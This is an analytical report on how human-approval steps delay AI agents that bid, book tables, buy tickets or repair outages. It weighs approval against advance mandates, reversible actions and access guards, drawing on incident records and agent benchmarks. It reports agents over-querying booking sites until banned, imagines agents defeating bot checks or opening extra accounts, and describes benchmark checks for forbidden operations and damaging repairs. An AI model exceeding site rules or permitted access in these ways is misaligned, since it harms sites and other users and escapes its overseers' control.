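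A program can catch some errors without making the agent wait for a person. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) found that small models choosing a bid lost little through bad arithmetic. More often, they ran out of space to reason, or worked out the best bid and then picked another, tending towards the highest. A program recovered most of the loss by comparing the final bid with the model's own figures and substituting a calculator's answer when the two disagreed.

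Judging how much to offer may be harder. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models in repeated auctions with hidden customer preferences and changing demand. The best model earned less than a third of the profit possible with hindsight. The task differs from bidding on a camera, but the result is a reason for users to set the maximum themselves.

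### eBay's rules on agents

An agent also needs eBay's permission to bid on the site. eBay's user agreement already prohibited robots and other automated tools without its express consent. Since 20 February 2026, the ban has explicitly covered "buy-for-me agents", "LLM-driven bots" and any automated process that tries to place orders without human review, according to Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*. Mingas (2026) says in *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* that the aim is to protect the experience of human buyers.

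The agreement prohibits unauthorised automated access for any purpose, so pausing for the user's approval does not by itself make an agent's bid acceptable, even though the agreement mentions human review. In late 2025, eBay had put similar wording in its robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated visitors. Modern Retail's *The Marketplace Boom* (2025) notes that such files are only advisory.

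eBay has since blocked some agents from even looking at its listings. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, describes a user whose Muse agent had compiled a daily list of watches for several weeks until it lost access. eBay said this was not a blanket ban and that it permits AI search and some navigation with an agent's help, but it did not explain why it had blocked Muse.

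Where eBay lets an agent search, the agent can find a camera and suggest a maximum bid, and the user can check the listing and enter the amount. eBay's proxy system then responds to rival bids immediately, so the user's review can take hours without delaying later bids.

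## Reports of agents competing for reservations and tickets

A booking site usually gives an available table to the first diner who confirms it, so an agent has to act when the table appears. Restaurants have no equivalent of eBay's proxy bidding, which lets a bidder set a maximum in advance. In 2026, diners and restaurants began reporting that AI agents were competing for tables. Their reports show that popular tables go very quickly, but contain little evidence about how many go to agents.

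### What people saw and what they inferred

In August 2026, Resy banned a user whose agent kept looking for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a sought-after restaurant in New York. Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, links to CNN's report of the case and says the agent checked "hundreds of times every hour of the day". This is good evidence that at least one agent searched far more often than a person would, but not that it took a table from anyone else.

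Barmann tried to book a table at Julius' Castle in San Francisco when the restaurant released its tables on OpenTable at noon on 9 November. Whenever Barmann chose a time, the site showed an error that the table was no longer available. Within about 90 seconds, every table for a month was gone. Barmann found it hard to believe that people had booked them all by clicking and typing.

Barmann saw the tables sell out but only suspected that bots had booked them, and a popular restaurant can sell out this fast without bots. Suppose it releases 1,200 tables while 3,000 people are waiting, and each person takes between 20 seconds and two minutes to book, with every time in that range equally likely. The tables would run out after 60 seconds, or after 100 seconds if only 1,500 people were waiting.

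Cardholder perks may also keep some tables from the public. American Express owns Resy, and Fortune (2024) reports that some of the company's highest-paying cardholders can get exclusive reservations at the best times and preferential notice when tables open up. Complaints about bots are older than today's agents. The Star's *Restaurant owners are fed up with reservation-hoarding bots* (2023) describes Don Angie, a New York restaurant that released its tables on Resy at 9:00, seven days ahead, though diners who tried to book rarely saw any.

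The British reports are less specific. Business Quarter cites a Guardian article, published on 28 November, about restaurants that had received automated enquiries by phone and online. Some were reconsidering their reliance on digital booking systems. Muse was an obvious possible source, because Meta had launched it in Britain only four days earlier and its help page allows up to 20 Muse calls a day. But *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that nobody has confirmed that Muse made the calls. Nobody has published industry figures on the scale of the problem.

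Some evidence suggests that few people use agents for errands like these. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports near-zero use at those three companies. Agents could still be common at the few restaurants where speed matters most, since diners have little reason to use one where tables are easy to get. Booking platforms could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many successful bookings came from automated accounts.

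### Where an approval loses the table

Suppose a restaurant releases its tables at 9:00 and they all go within 90 seconds, as at Julius' Castle. The user's agent has already logged in, but it needs approval to book:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | The restaurant releases its tables |
| 9:00:10 | The agent finds a table for four on Friday at 19:30 |
| 9:00:15 | The agent asks the user for approval |
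| 9:01:30 | Other diners have booked the last table |
| 9:02:15 | The user approves |
| 9:02:20 | The agent submits the booking and the site rejects it |

A user who takes two minutes to reply is too late to get a table. Even one who is watching the screen and approves in ten seconds has fewer tables to choose from. If tables go at an even pace, other diners take a ninth of those the restaurant released during that delay, probably starting with the best times.

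The result depends on when the site stops offering the table to other customers. Some sites reserve an item as soon as a customer selects it. The RealReal reserves items in a customer's cart for 20 minutes, and ticket sellers commonly reserve selected seats. If the restaurant's site reserves a selected table for five minutes, the agent can select it at 9:00:12, ask the user, and still complete the booking at 9:02:20. The same agent fails on sites that reserve nothing until the customer confirms.

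On a site that holds tables during checkout, the agent should therefore select the table before asking the user. If it asks "Shall I try for 19:30?" first, the table isn't held while it waits for an answer. In Tom's Guide's *I use ChatGPT to do all of my restaurant bookings*, ChatGPT follows the better order, handling most of the booking before the user adds contact details and confirms. Resy has a similar arrangement inside ChatGPT, where the diner selects a time, enters their details and confirms.

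Diners may not know which kind of site they are using. Barmann quotes a comment from somebody who tried to book a one-night pizza event at A16, another San Francisco restaurant, and had a table for two in checkout when "within two seconds, everything was gone". If the comment is accurate, reaching the checkout did not secure the table. On sites that do hold tables during checkout, some of the tables that disappear in a sudden sell-out may be in other people's checkouts. They will reappear if those people don't finish booking, so an agent should look again a few minutes later.

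A scheduled release at least gives the user a chance to be ready. Cancelled tables appear without warning, which is why the agent at 4 Charles Prime Rib was checking so often. The value of frequent checks is easy to estimate. Suppose again that a free table has a 50% chance of being taken in any five minutes, and that the agent checks at regular intervals:

| Checks per hour | Chance the table is free when the agent first looks | Chance it is still free after an 18-minute wait for approval |
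|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% |
| 12 | 72% | 6% |
| 60 | 93% | 8% |
| 300 | 99% | 8% |

Increasing checks from 60 to 300 an hour adds about five percentage points if the agent can book immediately, and almost nothing if it has to wait for approval. A user who keeps the approval step and lets the agent check every 12 seconds risks a ban for very little gain. The cheaper monitoring method in SentinelBench, which looked at a page every second, would be worse still on a booking site that requires a new search for each check, because it would make 3,600 requests an hour.

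Security checks can also require the user to step in during a booking. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reports that Tock, another booking site, had started asking users to tick a box to verify that they were real people, and that Resy used both these boxes and two-factor authentication, which typically requires a code from the user's phone. A user can often deal with a login code the evening before, but a check that appears during the booking makes the agent wait for the user, as an approval step would, even if the user has told it to go ahead without asking.

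### Permission signed before the sale

Advance authority lets the user decide before the table or ticket becomes available. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced with more than 60 other organisations in September 2025, is a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. It shows how advance authority can work when the user is absent, for example through an instruction to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

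The protocol relies on mandates, which are digital documents with a cryptographic signature. The signature lets a seller or bank verify who approved the document and that nobody has changed it since. In the version Google first published, a purchase of two concert tickets would go roughly as follows:

1. On Thursday, the user tells the agent to buy two tickets for a concert on 12 June, for at most $300 in total, from the official seller.
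2. The agent puts these conditions into an Intent Mandate. The user reads it and signs it.
3. Tickets go on sale at 10:00 on Saturday, while the user is on a plane. The agent finds two for $280, and the seller signs a description of the exact tickets and the price.
4. The purchase meets the conditions, so the agent generates a Cart Mandate for it without asking again. The user's signature from Thursday is the proof of permission.
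5. A Payment Mandate tells the bank and the card network that an agent is making the purchase and that the user is not present. They can take this into account when they decide whether to allow the payment.

If the user were present, they would sign the Cart Mandate themselves after seeing the exact tickets and price, and waiting for that approval would bring back the delay. When the user is absent, the only wait for a person is on Thursday, two days before a delay could do any harm.

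An Intent Mandate can limit the price and timing of a purchase. The original specification also had fields for permitted sellers, particular products, whether the purchase must be refundable, and when the permission expires. A program can check such conditions in a fraction of a second. If the agent breaks one by trying to spend $400 or buy from a reseller, the program can reject the purchase without diagnosing the agent's mistake.

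Other mistakes can happen within the limits. If the band plays at 15:00 and 20:00 on 12 June and the user never mentioned a time, the agent may buy tickets for the afternoon. The seats may be behind a pillar, or the user's friend may have dropped out on Friday. If the user has given the same job to two agents, both may buy tickets, and each purchase will be valid on its own. The signature proves that the user agreed to the conditions, which could help in a dispute over who should pay, but not that the user wanted these particular tickets.

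Part of the instruction is also in ordinary language, which the agent has to interpret. "Good seats" could mean seats near the stage or seats in the middle. If a seller is unsure what the user wants, the protocol lets the seller require the user to come back and confirm. This is reasonable when someone is buying a sofa, but when a concert sells out in a minute, the delay will often leave the user without tickets.

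Limits on the date, location and party size are valuable even if they catch only some errors. In the earlier restaurant example, where the agent was wrong 5% of the time and each error cost $50, acting at once was worth $92.50 on average. If the limits stopped two in five of the wrong bookings, that average would rise to $93.50 without any added delay.

Most restaurant bookings involve no payment, so they don't need a payments protocol, but a user can still write the same kind of conditions for them. The protocol becomes relevant when a restaurant requires a deposit. If this comes up during a phone call, Gemini currently hands the decision back to the user. A signed limit such as "deposits of up to $40" could make that unnecessary.

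### Book now and cancel later

An agent can also avoid the wait by booking first and letting the user cancel. Free cancellation lets the diner undo almost any error, but the restaurant may object. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of Golden Steer in New York, told Grub Street, in remarks quoted by Barmann, that bookings made with AI were the most likely to be cancelled and to contain mistakes, such as a table for five booked for a party of two.

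This is one owner's experience, without any counts, and a restaurant can't always tell which bookings an agent made. Staff may be more likely to suspect an agent when something goes wrong, which would make agents look worse than they are. But the complaint is plausible, because agents make booking easier, so people will probably make more bookings they aren't sure about.

The cost of a cancellation to a restaurant depends mostly on when it happens. Suppose a table brings in $120 after the cost of the food, and an agent books it on Tuesday at 18:02 for Friday evening. If the user cancels at 18:20 that day, a restaurant that is always full will almost certainly fill the table again. If there is a 1% chance that it won't, the average loss is $1.20. If the user instead cancels on Friday at 18:00, and the restaurant has a 50% chance of finding another party in time, the average loss is $60.

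Booking first is therefore easy to defend when the user decides soon afterwards. The agent can set a deadline, for example by cancelling the table if the user hasn't confirmed it within two hours. A user who answers late may lose a table they wanted, but they would have had only a few minutes to reply if the agent had asked before booking.

An agent that books tables at three restaurants so that its user can choose on the night is harder to defend. The user gets this choice for free, but two restaurants each lose $60 on average if the cancellations arrive at 18:00. Other diners also lose out, because they saw no free tables all week. If agents make this effortless and everybody does it, restaurants will look fuller than they are, and diners will have even more reason to book several tables.

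Resellers already create this problem on purpose. Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend* describes a marketplace that restricts sellers who sell fewer than half of their listings and bans them only if they sell less than a quarter. A seller can therefore keep operating while many of their reservations go unsold. No-show fees don't always help. The Hustle's *In the battle for restaurant reservations, it’s diners vs. bots* notes that restaurants can lose these fees when a bot books with an invalid credit card.

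A wrong party size is a different kind of error because the diners may not cancel. The two diners sit at a table for five, and the restaurant loses three seats for the evening. A limit on party size would have prevented this, and a clear confirmation message might have too, since most people would notice the wrong number.

### Bans and approved routes

Resy closes accounts that misuse its platform, cancels suspicious reservations and blocks automated traffic. Its chief executive told Fox Business that bots and resale affected less than 2% of its restaurants, though badly. He said a task force had halved the no-shows they caused. The figures come from the company and concern resale more than personal agents. Cote, a Korean steakhouse in New York, hired extra people to review bookings every day and cancel any that seemed to come from bots.

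Such checks can wrongly flag an agent that books one table for its owner's birthday, because it may look much like a reseller's program, particularly if it searches constantly. The owner then risks losing the account, including any bookings they made by hand. Direct Message News says that platforms have also banned users of Instinct.

The restrictions extend beyond restaurants. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), quoting The Verge, reports that Delta Air Lines prevents agents from booking tickets for users. The banks JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons, and Yelp, a review site, admits only agents covered by its paid data licensing programme. Amazon told Meta that Muse's continued access broke its policies. Some users have found that their agents can no longer use the websites of Cars.com and Amtrak, the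 American passenger railway, but neither block has been explained.

Even if the user has fully authorized a purchase in advance, an agent can't buy a ticket from a site that blocks it. If the agent discovers the block only when tickets go on sale, the user may not have time to take over. The agent should therefore test its access the day before and tell the user if they will have to buy the ticket themselves.

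Companies are also opening approved routes for agents. Meta has agreements with retailers such as Walmart and Best Buy, and OpenTable is one of its partners for Muse. Resy lets people in the United States find available tables through Claude and ChatGPT. These routes make a site less likely to mistake an agent for an attacker and spare it constant page requests, but they don't necessarily make booking faster. Resy says diners using the ChatGPT version still have to confirm, which is fine for most ordinary bookings but will often be too slow for a restaurant that fills in 90 seconds.

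A platform could also send an alert when a table becomes free, as Resy's owner does for some cardholders. One alert would replace hundreds of searches. But if it goes to a thousand agents at once, they will again compete for the table, and those that must ask their users before booking will lose to those that can book immediately.

### Laws on bots and resale

New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, in force since February 2025, requires a third-party service to have a written agreement with a restaurant before it lists or sells the restaurant's tables. The National Restaurant Association's *3rd party reservations unappetizing to customers* supports this approach and compares it to many states' rules for food delivery companies. The ban on resale does not seem to apply to diners who use an agent to book their own dinner, because they aren't selling anything.

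Services that find tables for a fee are harder to classify, and Jackson asks whether they are legal. Columbia News Service's *New York Banned Reservation Resales* (2025) reports that one platform planned to test the law with AI. The founder of Appointment Trader, a resale marketplace, had promised to follow the letter of the law. But he argued that ordinary people would have no better chance of getting into the most popular restaurants without such marketplaces, because there are more diners than tables. Tables would be scarce without resale too, but resale changes who gets them. The Hustle reports that a table for two at Semma, an Indian restaurant in New York, was once listed for $480.

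The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 covers concerts, plays, sports and similar events at venues that hold more than 200 people, but not restaurant tables. It prohibits people from getting around a ticket seller's security measures or purchase limits, and from selling tickets they know, or should know, were obtained this way. The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under it in 2021, against three ticket brokers in New York who agreed to pay a total of $3.7 million.

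The BOTS Act does not ban automation itself, so an agent that buys two tickets through a route the seller permits is probably within the law. It may break the law if it defeats a test meant to keep bots out or opens extra accounts to exceed a four-ticket limit, even if its user plans to attend the concert. A user who authorises an agent to "do whatever it takes" is therefore taking a legal risk, even if they set a price limit.

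British regulators have so far relied on existing consumer law. Business Quarter reports that the Competition and Markets Authority persuaded Meta to change Muse's terms before the launch, and that it expects companies to give customers meaningful control over how independently their agents act. Letting customers choose between approving each booking and setting limits in advance would seem to meet that expectation, though neither option protects the restaurant.

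### Deposits, limits and draws

A deposit makes a speculative booking expensive. OpenTable told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that online payments help reduce no-shows. OpenTable earns fees on them and gave no figures, but the claim makes sense because a diner who has paid $60 has a reason to turn up. Deposits also make an agent's mistakes more costly for its user. If the $50 error in the restaurant example became $200, a hold would prevent $5 of losses on average instead of $1.25. This is still far less than the $85.50 wait cost, so a limit agreed in advance remains the better protection.

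Some restaurants limit how many reservations an account can make in a week, according to Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud*. This does little harm to ordinary diners and makes it harder for one person to book many tables, unless that person can open more accounts. People still compete on speed when a restaurant uses deposits or weekly limits, because the first person to confirm gets the table.

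A draw does end the competition on speed. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller, Kübler and Kurino, 2021) examines this idea for appointments at public offices, such as visa interviews and passport renewals. These appointments are free, but in many countries scalpers book them under false names and sell them. When a customer pays, the scalper cancels a booking and immediately rebooks the slot in the customer's name. This works because a cancelled appointment is available at once to whoever is fastest, and the scalper knows exactly when it will appear.

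Hakimov and colleagues propose a batch system in which the office collects applications over a set period and then allocates the appointments at random. Cancelled appointments go into a later batch, so a scalper can't cancel one and be sure of getting it back for a customer. The scalper could still apply in the customer's own name, but this gives the customer no better chance than applying for free, so the customer has no reason to pay.

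The researchers compared the two systems in a mathematical model and then in laboratory experiments with people. In both, scalpers could profitably book and sell appointments under first come, first served when demand was high enough. Scalpers were not active under the batch system. The experiments did not include AI agents or restaurants, but the main result depends on how the system treats speed, which would be the same for any kind of applicant.

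A batch also lets an agent hold a request for its user without hurting its chances. If a restaurant accepts applications from Monday at 9:00 until Tuesday at 9:00, an agent that waits 18 minutes for its user has the same chance as one that applies instantly, and the user has time to check the date, branch and cancellation terms. Most people booking a table for next month don't need an answer the same day.

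For a lottery to work, restaurants would need to verify each applicant, perhaps with a payment card or phone number, and match the name at the door. Restaurants usually ask only for a name, whereas public offices check identity documents, so a scalper who wins a table under a false name can sell it without changing the booking. People could also enter under several names. If 1,200 people apply for 40 tables, each has about a 3% chance, but someone who enters under ten names has about a 29% chance of winning at least one table, and an agent could submit all ten entries in seconds.

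Draws also attract people who don't particularly want the table, because entering is free. Some of them will win and not show up, so a restaurant may need a deposit as well. A random draw also gives a couple celebrating an anniversary the same chance as somebody who applied to 30 restaurants out of curiosity, although a race doesn't reliably favour the couple either.

Late cancellations are the hardest to allocate by draw. If a table for 19:30 on Friday becomes free at 18:00 that evening, the restaurant can't wait for a draw the next morning. It could run a 15-minute draw among people on a waiting list, but a user in a meeting would miss it unless they had told their agent in advance to accept.

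## What incident records show about delay in outages

A late repair to a broken website is still useful, unlike a late attempt to book a restaurant table. Operators often publish minute-by-minute accounts of their worst outages, which show when people acted and what delayed them. Most of these accounts involve engineers and conventional automation, so they are evidence about delay but not about the skill of AI agents.

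### From the first alert to full repair

An outage has four main stages. Detection ends when a person or an alarm notices the fault, and diagnosis ends when somebody knows what to change. First relief comes when most users have a usable service again. Full repair may take much longer, because engineers also have to deal with damaged data and unfinished jobs.

Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks, published a timeline of its outage on 5 December 2025. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) does the same for an outage at GitHub, where programmers store and share code. All times are in UTC:

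| | Cloudflare, 2025 | GitHub, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | 08:47 | 22:52 |
| Automatic alerts | 08:50 | 22:54 |
| Engineers identify the problem | Time not given | 23:02 |
| First relief | 09:11 | 11:12 the next day |
| Full repair | 09:12 | 23:03 the next day |

An agent that needs approval for a repair waits between diagnosis and first relief, after it has chosen the repair but before it is allowed to make it. If the repair doesn't work, the agent may have to ask again for the next one.

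The effect of the wait depends on how long the other stages take. Ten extra minutes would have made Cloudflare's 25-minute outage 40% longer but would hardly have lengthened GitHub's. Diagnosis alone can take hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Cloudflare's engineers needed about two and a half hours to find the cause of another outage, in November 2025. They suspected an attack because the company's status page had gone offline at the same time, for an unrelated reason.

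An agent can shorten the wait by calling an engineer before it has a repair to propose. Suppose the agent needs eight minutes to find the fault and the engineer needs ten minutes to wake up and log in. If the agent calls at the first alarm, it waits only two minutes for the engineer after finding the fault. But calling this early will sometimes wake people for faults that clear up by themselves.

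### What ten minutes of downtime cost

Splunk's *The Hidden Costs of Downtime* (2026) estimates that an outage costs one of the world's 2,000 largest companies an average of $15,000 a minute, or about $900,000 an hour. Oxford Economics, a research firm, surveyed 2,000 executives in 20 countries for the report. New Relic (2025) surveyed more than 1,700 engineers and IT managers and found a median cost of $2 million an hour, but only for high-impact outages. Both companies sell software for monitoring computer systems, so both benefit from high figures.

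The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, asks about the cost of a whole incident. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that 43% of respondents put the cost of their latest major outage below $100,000, 37% between $100,000 and $1 million, and 20% higher. Only 94 people answered, and they gave their own estimates. At Splunk's rate, an outage that cost less than $100,000 would have lasted under seven minutes, so the rate is probably far too high for many organisations.

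If an agent at the average company in Splunk's figures finds the right repair but waits ten minutes for approval, the wait costs $150,000 at $15,000 a minute. That rate includes fines, ransoms and legal costs, which don't rise steadily with each minute. Lost revenue accounts for $95 million of the $300 million that the average company loses in a year. Counting only lost revenue, the ten minutes cost about $47,500.

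Even the lower figure is an average over all hours. An online shop loses less at three in the morning than during a sale, and some customers will come back later to buy.

### GitHub's 43 seconds

GitHub kept the main copies of its databases on the US East Coast. During maintenance on 21 October 2018, its main data centre there lost contact with the company's network hub for 43 seconds. In response, Orchestrator, a program that manages the databases, automatically made the West Coast copies the main ones.

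When the connection returned, GitHub's software immediately began saving new data on the West Coast. The East Coast databases still held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest database groups. Each coast had data that the other lacked, so GitHub couldn't safely switch back. It also couldn't leave things as they were, because many of its applications ran on the East Coast and became too slow when every database request had to cross the country.

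GitHub's engineers restored several terabytes of data from backups and waited for the remaining copies to catch up. This took longer than they expected because people in Europe and America started work and added to the load. The engineers then had to process more than five million delayed notifications to other programs and 80,000 delayed website updates. GitHub's service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes in total.

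A one-minute hold on the automatic switch would probably have prevented the GitHub outage, since the connection came back after 43 seconds. The hold would also have added a minute to any outage in which switching was the right response. The GitHub outage lasted 1,451 minutes, so preventing one like it would save as much time as about 1,450 such holds would add. The true number of holds is lower, because for much of that day GitHub was slow or showed old information but was not completely down.

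Nobody could have known at 22:52 that the connection would return so soon. If the data centre had stayed offline for hours, waiting a minute before switching would not have helped, though a switch to the West Coast would still have worked badly. Successful automatic switches rarely lead to a public report, so published cases make automation look worse than it is.

GitHub responded by planning to stop Orchestrator from moving the main databases between regions. It did not require approval for every switch, and it considered automatic switches within a region generally safe. This keeps switching fast where the systems can cope with the change.

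Much of the delay was also deliberate, because GitHub put keeping users' data consistent ahead of a quick recovery. It could perhaps have restored normal service sooner by discarding what users had saved on the West Coast, but this would have destroyed more than half an hour of their work.

### CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, it released a faulty update that crashed millions of computers, according to The Hacker News (2024). CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company released updates. The first was for new versions of the program, which went to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everybody else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

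The faulty update took the other route, called Rapid Response Content, which delivers data files that define the suspicious behaviour the program looks for. CrowdStrike sent these files out without a staged release so that its software could keep up with new threats.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to files that could refer to 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the last piece, so the program never had to look it up. One of the new entries required a particular value, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read it. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because it was also written as if the program supplied 21.

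A manager's approval might not have stopped the faulty CrowdStrike file, because it had passed its checks and four earlier releases of the same type had worked. Testing it on a few computers first probably would have helped, since the crash came as soon as the program handled the next relevant event. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, with a pause after each stage to collect data. This kind of hold reveals errors through that data, so it doesn't depend on how carefully somebody reads an approval request.

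Staged releases leave the last customers to receive an update unprotected for longer, which matters when attackers are already using a new technique. In this case the delay would probably have done little harm, because CrowdStrike intended the update to collect information about possible new techniques, which could presumably have waited an hour. It is harder to know how many attacks the company's earlier rapid updates had stopped and how many a slower release would have let through.

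CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update file after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Customers took much longer to recover. Ten days after the release, the number of its Windows installations online was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

### Outages that access controls prolonged

In October 2021, Facebook disconnected its own data centres from the internet. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command meant to check network capacity, but it shut down every connection between the data centres. According to Facebook (2021), the program that should have blocked the command had a bug.

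The engineers couldn't log in remotely because the network was down, and the outage had also broken many of the tools they normally used to investigate. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where security measures made it hard to enter the buildings and modify the equipment. Getting permission and access took extra time, though Facebook does not say how much.

Facebook's infrastructure chief still thought the security was worth the slower recovery, because it protects the company every day and an outage like this should be rare. That is plausible, but it is a judgement, because nobody can count the break-ins the security prevented.

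Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that in both of the company's outages that autumn, security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, which lengthened the repairs. In November, many customers who weren't already logged in also couldn't change their settings, because the login page for Cloudflare's control panel relied on a Cloudflare service that was down.

In the December outage, 21 minutes passed between the first alerts and the reversal, but Cloudflare does not say how much of that time went to getting access and how much to diagnosis. It has since tried to shorten the delay. Previously, only a handful of people could use its emergency procedures, which gave them few tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services, and more than 200 people had practised using them. The company now decides before an outage who may act, which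 is a form of advance authority.

An agent that needs approval could have the same problem. If it sends its request over the network that has failed, even an engineer ready to answer immediately may never see it. The approval system therefore needs its own connection and login.

### Taking reversible steps first

Engineers can often restore a service before they fully understand what went wrong. They can go back to the previous version of the software, send visitors to a healthy data centre, or pause a job that is damaging data. If the step doesn't help, they can usually undo it. But a mistake in deleting files or restoring an old backup over newer data may be permanent. An agent could therefore take easily reversed steps immediately and delay only those that risk permanent loss.

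Cloudflare already automates some of this. Its teams define in advance how to tell whether a new release is working. The release then goes out in stages, and the system automatically restores the previous version if the measurements get worse. Cloudflare now handles most changes to its settings the same way. In one week, it started more than 50 releases of a single service, each beginning with customers who use the free version. That pace would have been hard to maintain if a person had to approve every stage.

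Reversible steps can also do damage. GitHub lost about 200,000 notifications to other programs after pausing them to protect users' data. The pause had seemed harmless because GitHub could send them later, but they passed an internal expiry time and the system dropped them when GitHub restarted notifications. Facebook had to bring its services back gradually because a sudden surge in traffic and electricity use could have caused new failures. At Knight Capital, removing the new software made the losses worse.

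Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers turned off an internal testing tool, which looked safe because the tool had no effect on customers' traffic. The change reached the whole network within seconds and exposed an old bug, which disrupted websites that accounted for 28% of the traffic Cloudflare handled. Reversing the change took about a minute once the engineers decided to do it, but by then the outage had lasted 24 minutes.

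An agent's authority should therefore depend on the size of a step as well as on whether somebody can undo it. Restarting one server out of a hundred without asking is much less risky than restarting all of them, and the agent can continue with the rest if the first one recovers.

### How often repair agents get it wrong

*Beyond the $600 Billion Cost of Downtime* (Hathi, 2026) reports that 44% of technology leaders in Splunk's survey said their companies already use agents for outages. Half of the technology leaders also reported an outage in the past year that involved incorrect automation by AI. The survey doesn't show how many outages the same systems prevented or shortened, although 56% of those using AI said it had reduced their risk of downtime.

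Benchmarks give a more direct measure, but they differ in what they count as a repair. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. ITBench, which has 42 scenarios of this kind, counts an incident as resolved when its alert clears, so an agent could pass even if it broke something else. In ITBench-AA, a related test with 59 tasks, the agent only has to identify the cause of a fault from recorded data and does not repair anything.

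Incident-Arena tests whether repairs are also safe. Its 20 tasks use copies of working business software, including an online shop, and the agent has an hour for each. After the agent finishes, a program measures errors and response times while visitors continue to use the system. The program also restarts the affected part or triggers the fault again. It checks that the agent has not damaged protected data or changed anything outside its permitted area, so an agent fails if it clears a backlog by deleting the waiting jobs.

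The best agent tested passed 64.3% of the time. Failures included wrong diagnoses and incomplete repairs as well as harmful changes, so the agent's 35.7% failure rate is not the rate at which it caused damage.

Other tests suggest that an agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still fail to repair it. Fu and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid repair. In another benchmark, DBA-Bench, human database experts safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. This is some reason to ask an expert, but the experts in that test made the repairs themselves, and an engineer who glances at an agent's proposal on a phone may catch far fewer mistakes.

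The break-even rule gives the damage a wrong repair would have to do to justify a hold. Suppose an agent is right 64.3% of the time, and an engineer takes ten minutes to answer and catches half of the wrong repairs. If a wrong repair makes the outage L minutes longer, the hold saves an average of 0.357 × 0.5 × L minutes and adds an average of 0.643 × 10 = 6.43 minutes. The hold shortens outages on average only if L is more than 36 minutes.

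The cost per minute cancels out, so the uncertainty in the surveys doesn't affect this calculation. The agent should make a change without asking if it can reverse a bad one in five minutes, but it should wait if a mistake could mean a day of restoring backups, as at GitHub. Acting early has another benefit that the calculation leaves out, since a harmless repair that fails may help the engineers find the right one.

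Agents also have trouble when problems overlap. In *SREGym* (2026), which tests agents on separate incidents, the best agents resolved up to 78.5%. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead required ten methods to keep a service running while about 60 faults appeared over an hour, with around six active at once. Each method got a turn every two minutes. One third of the score was for linking a fault to the right alerts, one third for then finding its cause, and one third for repairing it in time. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, and the agents almost never completed a repair while the fault was active.

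The benchmark removed each fault after four to twelve minutes. If the durations were evenly spread, even a perfect agent that had to wait ten minutes for approval would have been too late to repair three quarters of the faults. This estimate applies more to the test than to ordinary outages, because real faults don't usually disappear on schedule, and Tian and colleagues made their test busier than a typical hour.

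Their system also limits the agent with a program that responds immediately at any time of night. The program checks each change against a list of permitted targets and caps how much the agent can do in one turn. If the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, the program records it and the whole run loses half its score. The program can't assess whether a permitted restart is a good idea.

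When a permitted step still needs approval, the agent also needs a rule for what to do if the engineer doesn't answer. If the step is small and reversible, the agent can reasonably make the repair after a time-out. For a database restore, the agent would do better to call someone else, since a time-out can force a bad decision, as it did in Electric Elves.

### When attackers set the pace

Waiting to fix a security flaw is dangerous even when everything seems to be working, because attackers can use the flaw until somebody installs the update, or patch. But installing a patch too quickly may break the system. The patch itself may also help attackers find the flaw. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes Google's warning that criminals use language models to analyse patches and work out which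 flaws they fix.

Suppose a company could test a patch on a few computers for an hour before installing it everywhere. If the patch has a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 outage and the test would catch 80% of such faults, testing saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $500,000 = $8,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $5 million, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during that hour is below about 0.16%. The chance may be that low for a flaw nobody has announced, but not for one that attackers are already using across the internet.

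AI is shortening the time available to respond. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) reports that Nicole Perlroth, a former cybersecurity reporter, has written that the average time to exploit a flaw has fallen to minus seven days. Presumably, this would mean that attackers typically start a week before a fix or public warning. The number comes from a social media post, and a few flaws that attackers had used for months could account for much of it. If it is roughly right, many organisations are already late when a patch arrives, and each further hour of delay adds to the risk.

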